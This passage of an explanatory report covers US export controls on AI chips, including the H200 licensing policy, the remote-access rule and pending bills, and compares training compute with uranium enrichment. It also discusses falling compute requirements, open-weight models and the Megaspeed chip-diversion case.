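Chip companies objected, as did friendly governments outside the top tier. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. In May 2026 the bureau had to confirm that a Chinese-owned company outside China still needed a licence, as it had since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

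A second rule issued that January lasted longer. It followed the discovery that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had unknowingly produced silicon for an AI processor of Huawei, a Chinese company that had been under American restrictions for years. The customer who placed the order had not disclosed whom it was for. Under the new rule, a factory must presume that any advanced logic chip it makes is a listed data-centre chip. It can rebut the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's TPP and density, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the switches that do the calculating. An H100 has 80 billion. A factory can estimate the number of transistors from the size of the silicon, but it would have to rely on the customer to report the chip's speed.

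### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the American government would take a 25 percent share. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and better memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* called it substantially more powerful than any chip previously available for export to China, with over six times the processing power of the H20.

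The bureau put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. The rule, published in the government's official journal (Federal Register, 2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. It left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged. The new limits also seem designed around particular products, in this case to let them through. The rule names AMD's MI325X as an example, and that chip's TPP is within about half a percent of the limit.

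| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Within the January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8.0 | No |

Counting memory bandwidth corrected the omission that had made the H20 possible, though at a level far above the H20's.

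An applicant must meet several conditions before officials will consider the case. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. Exports may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese recipient must screen its users and keep out unauthorised ones. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are what the seller says they are.

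This is conditional supply, but most of the conditions protect American buyers or apply before the chips are exported. Once the chips arrive, the main safeguard is the customer's own screening. The change is also narrow, because the presumption of denial still applies to chips re-exported to China from a third country and to chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China.

The testing requirement may also have a financial purpose. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that Trump at the same time imposed a 25 percent duty on such foreign-made chips that pass through the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country to be tested, and the government can then charge an import duty.

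### Rented chips and five more countries

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent one. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in, say, a Malaysian data centre, and only the customer's data and results crossed the border.

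A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to AI chips. US officials were by then preoccupied with chip diversion, including the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. It also says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

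Under the new control, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 chips.

Running at full speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the 2023 executive order required developers to report a model. The rule therefore does not stop ordinary commercial customers, but it blocks a company that wants to rent enough chips in one place to train a very large model.

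Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked to work as a unit. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. The trigger list has the same weakness with natural uranium, since each supplier counts only its own exports towards the 500-kilogram limit. Splitting the order is less useful for training, which needs chips to work closely together, than for running finished models, which a company can do on separate machines.

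The licence requirement also applies after chips are sold. If a data centre in Thailand first serves local banks and later rents most of its capacity to a Chinese developer, that change alone can require a licence. Operators already over the limit when the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue the service. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal open to dispute.

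The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempts American companies operating there. It also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, and no entry on the American list now covers trained models.

### Bills before Congress

The executive branch could reverse its decisions on the H20 and H200 because Congress had let it choose which chips need a licence. Several members of Congress now want to put limits in law, and some of the strongest supporters are Republicans. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats pressed the president on the subject in September 2026, when he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

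Three bills have advanced together:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require ways of checking where exported chips are.
- The MATCH Act deals with the machines that make chips and aims to bring allied countries' controls into line with American ones.

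On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to the annual defence bill, giving them the last approval they needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. The House text released the following week included all three acts, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

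Strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips also have public support. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey, 57 percent supported them and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily take the decision on Blackwell chips away from the president, but it would apparently leave the January 2026 policy on the H200 in place.

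### Listing by speed and listing by purpose

The trigger list covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, and officials often have to use judgement to apply that test. Entry 3A090 requires hardly any judgement, because an exporter can calculate from a chip's datasheet whether the entry covers it, and will get the same answer as the licensing office.

The drawback of this precision, as with the centrifuge entry of 1984, is that everyone can see where the control stops. A country that wanted a rotor just outside the listed range had to find someone willing to make an unusual part for a suspicious customer. The leading chip manufacturer, by contrast, openly redesigns its own products to fall outside the controls for one of its largest markets, as it did with the A800, the H20 and the RTX 4090 D, which were all legal.

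The 600-hertz minimum for centrifuge motors follows from the physics of enrichment, so it helps to identify a kind of machine. The TPP threshold of 4,800 doesn't mark a comparable change in chips, because a chip at 4,700 can do the same work slightly more slowly, and a buyer can compensate by using a few more of them.

Speed limits also become outdated as computers improve. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), which preceded the Bureau of Industry and Security, raised the level at which it treated a computer as a supercomputer from 195 million theoretical operations a second to 1,500 million, and the government was already seeking agreement on 2,000 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the formula itself. An AI threshold that is never raised will eventually cover ordinary office and gaming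 equipment. The factory rule of January 2025 therefore raises the transistor limit for chips without fast memory to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

A test based on an item's purpose goes out of date more slowly than one based on its performance. Machines for chopping up used reactor fuel have had the same use since 1974, however much their design has improved. But purpose is little help in controlling chips, because the same H100 can train a weather model, a chatbot or a system for picking military targets. A zirconium tube meant for a reactor can be identified by its lack of hafnium, but an H100 has no feature that shows what it will be used for. The one purpose test in 3A090 is whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres, which distinguishes gamers from companies but doesn't show whether the eventual user is a hospital or an army.

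Entry 3A090 is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list than to the trigger list, because officials have to learn the purpose from the buyer. Since 2023 the American chip rules have added questions about who owns the customer, who will log in to the machines and whether the use has changed since the sale. The answers are not on a chip's datasheet, and they are much easier to falsify than its total processing performance.

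## Training compute compared with enriched uranium

The American rule on rented chips treats a data centre's computing power much as a nuclear inspector would treat an enrichment plant's capacity. Sastry and colleagues explained this comparison in a short appendix to their 2024 paper, and other writers have since used it.

### A chip as a centrifuge

The appendix compares two production chains. One runs from uranium ore through yellowcake to low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In the other, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model either below or above some level of capability. Both chains are long and expensive, and a government could monitor either.

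That arrangement matches chips with yellowcake, although training does not use chips up. A footnote has a better match, which compares an AI chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The units of work and the end products can then be paired too.

| Enriching uranium | Training a model |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Data |
| Centrifuge | AI chip |
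| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Separative work units (SWU) | FLOP |
| Highly enriched uranium | Weights of a highly capable model |

If chips correspond to centrifuges, chip controls are more like the trigger list's entry for centrifuges than like IAEA safeguards, under which inspectors mainly count uranium. Data corresponds to uranium in the table, but people can copy data freely, so nobody can keep accounts of it and controls have to apply to the chips instead.

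*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what nuclear material and AI chips have in common: civilian and military uses, high costs, quantities that officials can measure, and a small number of suppliers. The supply of chips may be even easier to control. Sastry and colleagues cite between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reuses the diagram to argue for a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

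### The work in a bomb and the work in a model

Engineers measure enrichment in SWU. American power reactors use about 13 million SWU a year, according to NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*. A bomb takes far less. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which at 90 percent enrichment means 27.78 kilograms of uranium. Suppose the plant starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste, known as tails. It then needs

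27.78 × (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 6,063 kilograms of natural uranium,

of which about 6,035 kilograms end up as tails.

The work depends on how thoroughly the plant separates the two isotopes. Engineers give every kilogram of uranium a value,

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)),

where x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the uranium gets closer to being all one isotope. The separative work is the value of the product and the tails minus the value of the uranium that went in:

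(27.78 × 1.758) + (6,035 × 5.771) − (6,063 × 4.869) ≈ 5,360 SWU.

If a simple centrifuge does 1 SWU a year, the job takes about 5,400 centrifuges running for a year.

For AI, take a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the reporting level in the 2023 executive order. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but in a real run it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40 percent of its top speed, one chip would need

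10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds,

or about 8,000 years. A company could do the same work with 8,000 H100s in a year, or with 32,000 in three months.

The two answers are close only by coincidence. The 25 kilograms has a basis in physics, but the officials who chose 10<sup>26</sup> could have picked a number ten times smaller, and 800 chips would then have been enough. In both cases, though, the capacity of civilian industry far exceeds the amount that worries governments. The enrichment work that goes into a year's fuel for American reactors could produce about 2,400 significant quantities. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI. The data centre could in principle finish the run in two days.

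### A requirement that keeps falling

Better centrifuges or chips reduce the number of machines a project needs. But the separative work needed to produce a given quantity and grade of enriched uranium is the same today as it was in 1945. A plant can save a little of that work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. Tails of 0.5 percent would reduce the total to about 4,300 SWU but nearly double the natural uranium required.

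The amount of fissile material in a bomb is also hard to reduce. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture puts the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, at about half a ton for uranium enriched to 20 percent and surrounded by a beryllium reflector. It rises quickly at lower enrichment. Skilled designers can use less material by compressing it, but even an advanced programme needs about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium per bomb.

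AI developers, by contrast, keep reaching the same capability with less computing by improving algorithms and choosing better training data. If the computing required fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 8,000 chip-years now would take about 2,700 a year from now and 890 the year after.

A threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability is a cautious estimate by current standards. It comes from a 2024 study that found the requirement halving every eight months, or falling 2.83 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses three as a conservative figure but cites a newer estimate of six, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and got results from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, using a method it calls "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic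 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an average of 60 for matching a capability that someone has already reached, but that average depends on weights the author assigned by judgement.

The best recent summary is probably Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026. Its best guess for the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2 and 50 times a year. Projections for the 10<sup>26</sup> run differ greatly across that range.

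| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chip-years after one year | Chip-years after two years | Years until one H100 could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4,000 | 2,000 | 13 |
| 3 times | 2,700 | 890 | 8 |
| 10 times | 800 | 80 | 4 |
| 50 times | 160 | 3 | 2 |

The range is wide because companies seldom publish how much compute they used, and because models soon score too high on researchers' tests for the tests to distinguish between them. Some estimates also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures of roughly three- to fourfold, but one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the price of running models, which can fall even if the cost of training them doesn't.

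Two models on Epoch AI's capability index give a rough idea of how much the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147 and took an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than one-eightieth as much. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, though, and if its training run was unusually wasteful, the comparison overstates the gain.

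The last column of the table is the least reliable, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. It found the transformer 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a developer with only a few chips gains less from each new technique than the averages suggest. The pattern may not hold, because the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a hundred million times less than the training run in the calculation above.

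Even the slower rates of progress are a problem for a fixed limit. The remote-access rule allows about 760 H100s in one data centre without a licence. At 40 percent of top speed, these chips would need more than ten years for the 10<sup>26</sup> run. After two years of progress at threefold a year, they could train an equally capable model in 14 months, and at tenfold a year, in less than six weeks. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

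Faster hardware creates pressure to raise the threshold, as it did with the older limits on computer speed. Regulators have to lower a limit on AI chips to keep covering dangerous training runs, but raise it to avoid covering everyone else, and at some point they can't do both.

How much falling compute requirements matter depends on a government's goal. If it wants to keep a rival behind, they need not defeat the policy, because the leaders use the new techniques too and have more chips to use them on. Epoch AI's trend figures show the compute used to train leading language models growing fivefold a year. If the goal is to prevent anyone else from ever building a model with a particular dangerous ability, the controls become less effective as the requirements fall. Sastry and colleagues suggest in their list of open questions that compute controls may affect when a capability spreads rather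 than whether it does. Supply controls on centrifuges also mostly delayed proliferation rather than preventing it, though the physics of uranium did not shorten the delay every year.

### Finding the machines

Port authorities can install detectors for nuclear material, and many of the IAEA's methods use the radiation from uranium and plutonium to determine their exact composition. Chips emit no radiation, so an officer inspecting a crate of H100s has to open it or trust the paperwork. This helps smugglers, although they can also shield uranium from detectors.

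In other ways, chips are easier to keep track of than uranium. They come in whole units and can carry serial numbers, so an inspector can count them without allowing for material stuck in pipes. A large data centre is also hard to hide because it uses so much power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 8,000 of them can draw 5.6 megawatts, excluding cooling. By contrast, the small centrifuge plant that R. Scott Kemp described would run on a single diesel generator.

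For now, an enrichment plant is probably easier to conceal than a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but training runs will become easier to conceal as the compute requirement falls. If it falls threefold each year, after two years the 890 chips needed would draw about 0.6 megawatts, which one large diesel generator can supply.

### Copying the product

Stealing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but an inventory cannot reveal the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. The thief can then make as many further copies as storage allows.

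A developer can also let anyone download a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Amazon published one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Its weights, about 1.1 trillion of them, would fit on a portable drive at one byte each. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but fourteen H100s have enough memory to hold Ergo.

Sastry and colleagues see "no obvious parallels" in nuclear history to downloadable AI models. Published bomb designs are the closest parallel, but the three physicists in the Livermore experiment still had no plutonium. Someone who downloads a model has the finished product and needs only a moderate knowledge of machine learning to use it.

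Making weapons material from reactor fuel is partly like adapting a published AI model, because much of the enrichment or training has already been done. With 530 kilograms of fuel enriched to 5 percent, a plant would need only about 1,540 SWU to make one significant quantity, less than a third of the work needed from natural uranium. But a second bomb would require another 530 kilograms of fuel, which the supplier can refuse to sell, whereas nobody can withdraw a published model from people who have already downloaded it.

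The danger already exists in computer security. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same page reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card have matched the best AI within a year.

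Chips still matter after a model's weights are published, because users need them to run the model. A criminal who wants one working attack may need very few chips, but a government that wants to run millions of copies for weapons research or surveillance needs data centres, which export controls can still limit. Publication therefore weakens controls meant to stop small groups more than it weakens those meant to hold back a large state.

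### Learning from a larger model

A developer without a large model's weights can use its answers instead. In distillation, engineers ask the large model many questions and train a smaller one to imitate its replies. Learning from these worked examples takes much less computing than finding the same patterns in raw text.

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation described by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, the language model it learned from, with about 3 percent of the computing. If that ratio held for the 10<sup>26</sup> run, 8,000 chip-years would become 240. It may well not hold, since BERT was tiny by present standards and the lost 3 percent of capabilities could be the part that matters. Distillation also works best for followers, because somebody has to train the large model first.

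An AI company sells answers that a competitor could use to train its own model, whereas a nuclear power company's customers cannot make uranium out of the electricity they buy. The AI company can forbid such training in its contracts and look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but it cannot sell the service without handing over answers.

### How far behind the published models are

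On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

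Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's index put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found, using GLM-5.3, that the lag in computer security was six to seven months in October. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. The results on secret tests are probably nearer the truth, because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. All of these figures exclude the stronger models that companies have not released.

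Three to ten months is short compared with the years that nuclear supply controls seem to have gained. The chip buyers are also suppliers of models. The United States restricts chip sales to China, and Chinese companies publish the best free models, which anyone can use, including people neither government would want to have them.

### The case against the comparison

Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argue against the whole approach in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They say that AI has too many uses, that it doesn't depend on any input governments can withhold the way they withhold plutonium, and that its advantages come gradually.

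They are right about the range of uses. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry and is not itself a weapon. They add that having more physics PhDs makes it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. Sastry and colleagues concede in their footnote that it is easier to infer the purpose of enriched uranium than that of a capable model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says that nuclear programmes have a sharp line between civil and military work and that AI has none. The nuclear line is less sharp than that, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. But an inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5 percent or 90 percent, while a count of training FLOP does not show whether a model will be used to design medicines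 or cyberattacks.

Technologies with many uses are harder to control, but it can be done. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has controlled machine tools and furnaces since 1992 by keeping its list narrow. A limit that applies only to owners of thousands of data-centre chips does not affect nearly all users of AI. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the charge that an American–Chinese agreement to keep track of AI chips would amount to an "Orwellian dystopia". The objection will grow stronger, however, if the compute needed for dangerous training runs keeps falling. In a few years, a threshold low enough to catch those runs might also cover universities, hospitals and small companies, and officials would have to ask all of them what they were doing.

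The argument about inputs has weaker historical support. Kahn and Horowitz contrast copyable knowledge with the "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials" of nuclear technology. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful, and the Combined Development Trust failed to corner it. Enrichment capacity was scarce, and it depended on equipment, as AI does. On their reasoning, an export cartel needs to control something that nobody can get elsewhere. The most advanced chips currently meet that condition better than most centrifuge parts ever did.

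Kahn and Horowitz are more convincing about how long the controls will work. Chinese companies have strong reasons to copy the supply chain, smugglers already move chips around the controls, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that a policy built on hardware no longer suits AI, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. But it also says the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing power, and it favors keeping them as one layer among several. Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls give the controlling country "a window of time". Lisa Langdon Koch made a similar claim for nuclear controls, so the disagreement is largely about how long that time lasts and how to use it.

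The remaining argument against the comparison is that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude bomb changes how other countries treat it, while a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. States such as Iran have gained some influence by coming close to a bomb without building one, so the nuclear case is not quite all or nothing. Even so, a crude bomb would still give a country influence that a language model from 2020 would not.

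Controls may still be useful if AI's value rises by degrees, because keeping a rival six months behind then gives an advantage every month, even if the rival never stops advancing. Delaying a nuclear bomb by six months has much less benefit once the bomb exists. The main difficulty is deciding where to draw the line, since no amount of compute is equivalent to the 25-kilogram threshold for uranium. Particular harms may have something like a threshold. Once a free model can turn a security fix into a working attack, the existence of a better model makes little difference to the victim.

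The essay also grants that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* starts from that possibility and treats an attempt to dominate others through superintelligence as a bid for complete power, which a rival might justifiably threaten to sabotage. Anyone who thinks such a lasting advantage is likely will find the nuclear comparison too mild.

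Kahn and Horowitz recommend bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, instead of an agency like the IAEA. Standards are a sensible way to make AI products safe, but they do little to help a government keep a capability from an adversary, which is the purpose of the chip rules. The two approaches can therefore coexist.

### What an imperfect comparison can do

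An analogy can be useful even if it doesn't provide a policy to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from the discovery of fission to the regulation of power stations. Its main finding is that many of these works use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar.

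The comparison with uranium supplies a useful concept for AI, "breakout time", which nuclear analysts define as the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days. After a year with a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten days. Officials using breakout time for AI would therefore have to keep re-estimating it.

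Nuclear history also provides two warnings that do not depend on chips being like uranium. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson drawn for AI is that a rival will not accept an arrangement that makes the leader's advantage permanent. Another work, on Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, warns developers against putting off safety research in the belief that secrecy will keep competitors far behind.

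Hatz's third use is to widen the range of policies that people take seriously. If governments once discussed handing the atomic bomb to an international authority, a proposal for international control of large data centres sounds less outlandish. A famous precedent can also make a bad idea seem respectable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites the decades of diplomacy, and even military conflict, that nuclear enforcement has involved as a reason to be wary of similar measures for AI.

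Hatz's review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy in general terms. Most of these researchers had therefore already decided that the comparison was worth making. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the nuclear comparison, but it can't show that officials who think about uranium make better rules for chips.

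Other comparisons suit some parts of the problem better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to banking and to the treaty banning chemical weapons, which controls the ingredients of poison gas. Companies that rent out chips resemble banks because the regulated activity has to pass through them. Bank customers sometimes split a large payment into small ones to stay under a reporting limit, and a developer could divide a training run among several data centres to stay under a limit of 760 chips per site. Bank regulators have long experience of looking for this pattern across accounts, and officials enforcing the chip limit will probably need to learn to do the same across data centres.

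## Smuggling, rented computing and new chip makers

A barred buyer who wants computing power can smuggle American-designed chips, rent chips in another country, or buy chips made in their own country. How well the American rules work depends on how much each of these can supply. The rules start with a big advantage because very few companies can make an advanced AI chip.

### The few companies that make AI chips

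The table gives approximate shares for 2025.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet printing machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% |
| Designing data-centre AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | 80–90% of sales revenue |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly 100% together |

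Nvidia's market share matters least for export control because TSMC also makes most of the competing chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD. A rule that binds TSMC therefore covers nearly all of these chips. ASML's position is the hardest to challenge because it spent about two decades developing working extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use parts from hundreds of specialised suppliers.

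Only some of these companies are American, so the United States needs other governments to cooperate, as it did in CoCom. The American Action Forum, a think tank, points out that American controls have usually been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, which lets foreign companies take the business that American companies give up.

China also has some leverage. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors, but China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy. Chip factories need some of those materials, so a country that withholds chips from China risks disruption to its own supplies.

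This concentration also ends once the chips leave the factory. Nvidia sells them to server makers, who sell to cloud companies, who rent to thousands of customers, and chips can be diverted at every resale.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, once controlled it.

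According to New York Times reporting cited in McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company of Alice Huang's to a new Singapore company three weeks after the October 2023 rule on companies headquartered in China. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

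The Chinese technology company Alibaba then committed to being Megaspeed's main customer. Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company, and exports to Singapore did not require one at the time. According to its accounts, Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets by 2024 (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*).

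Reuters later reviewed internal Megaspeed records covering 110 contracts approved in 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total (The News International, *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur*, 2026). The records include $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit and an $804 million order for GB300 systems (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, 2026). These systems belong to the Blackwell generation, which Washington does not allow China to buy. The supplier in that order had links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker under American trade restrictions.

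Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. McGuire reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate. American rules did not forbid selling AI chips to a Chinese-owned company inside the United States, because nothing was exported. Aivres could buy the chips at home, build them into servers and ship them to a company in Singapore, and each step would look lawful by itself. Uranium nitrate left the country in much the same way in 1944, when Eastman Kodak made a domestic sale to the Treasury and nobody asked where the material was going.

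Three separate questions are easy to run together here:

- Did Megaspeed really have its headquarters in China? If so, its suppliers had needed licences since November 2023, even for chips that never left Malaysia.
- Did chips physically enter China? That would be diversion in the plainest sense.
- Did Megaspeed rent computing power to Alibaba from data centres outside China? Until November 2026 that was generally legal.

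A large contract with an Alibaba unit fits any of these. *The New York Times* traced how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which suggests that much of Megaspeed's business was renting them out. The report also linked Alibaba to a laboratory with military ties. *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Alibaba called the report "groundless".

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods. The licence requirement covers every item under American export rules, and officials will presume denial. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were diverting advanced chips or would do so, but it did not find that any diversion had taken place, according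 to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule at length. The Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows the law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The listing came seventeen months after Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Press reports allege that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. The listing stops new purchases but does not affect the chips Megaspeed already has.

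### What Nvidia's chief executive told Congress

Jensen Huang is Nvidia's president and chief executive and sits on its board. Some articles call him the former chief executive because he resigned on 12 November 2026 and Nvidia did not announce his return until 23 November. One is the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), published on 17 November. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only days before the vote, the board's chair had said it did not intend to bring him back.

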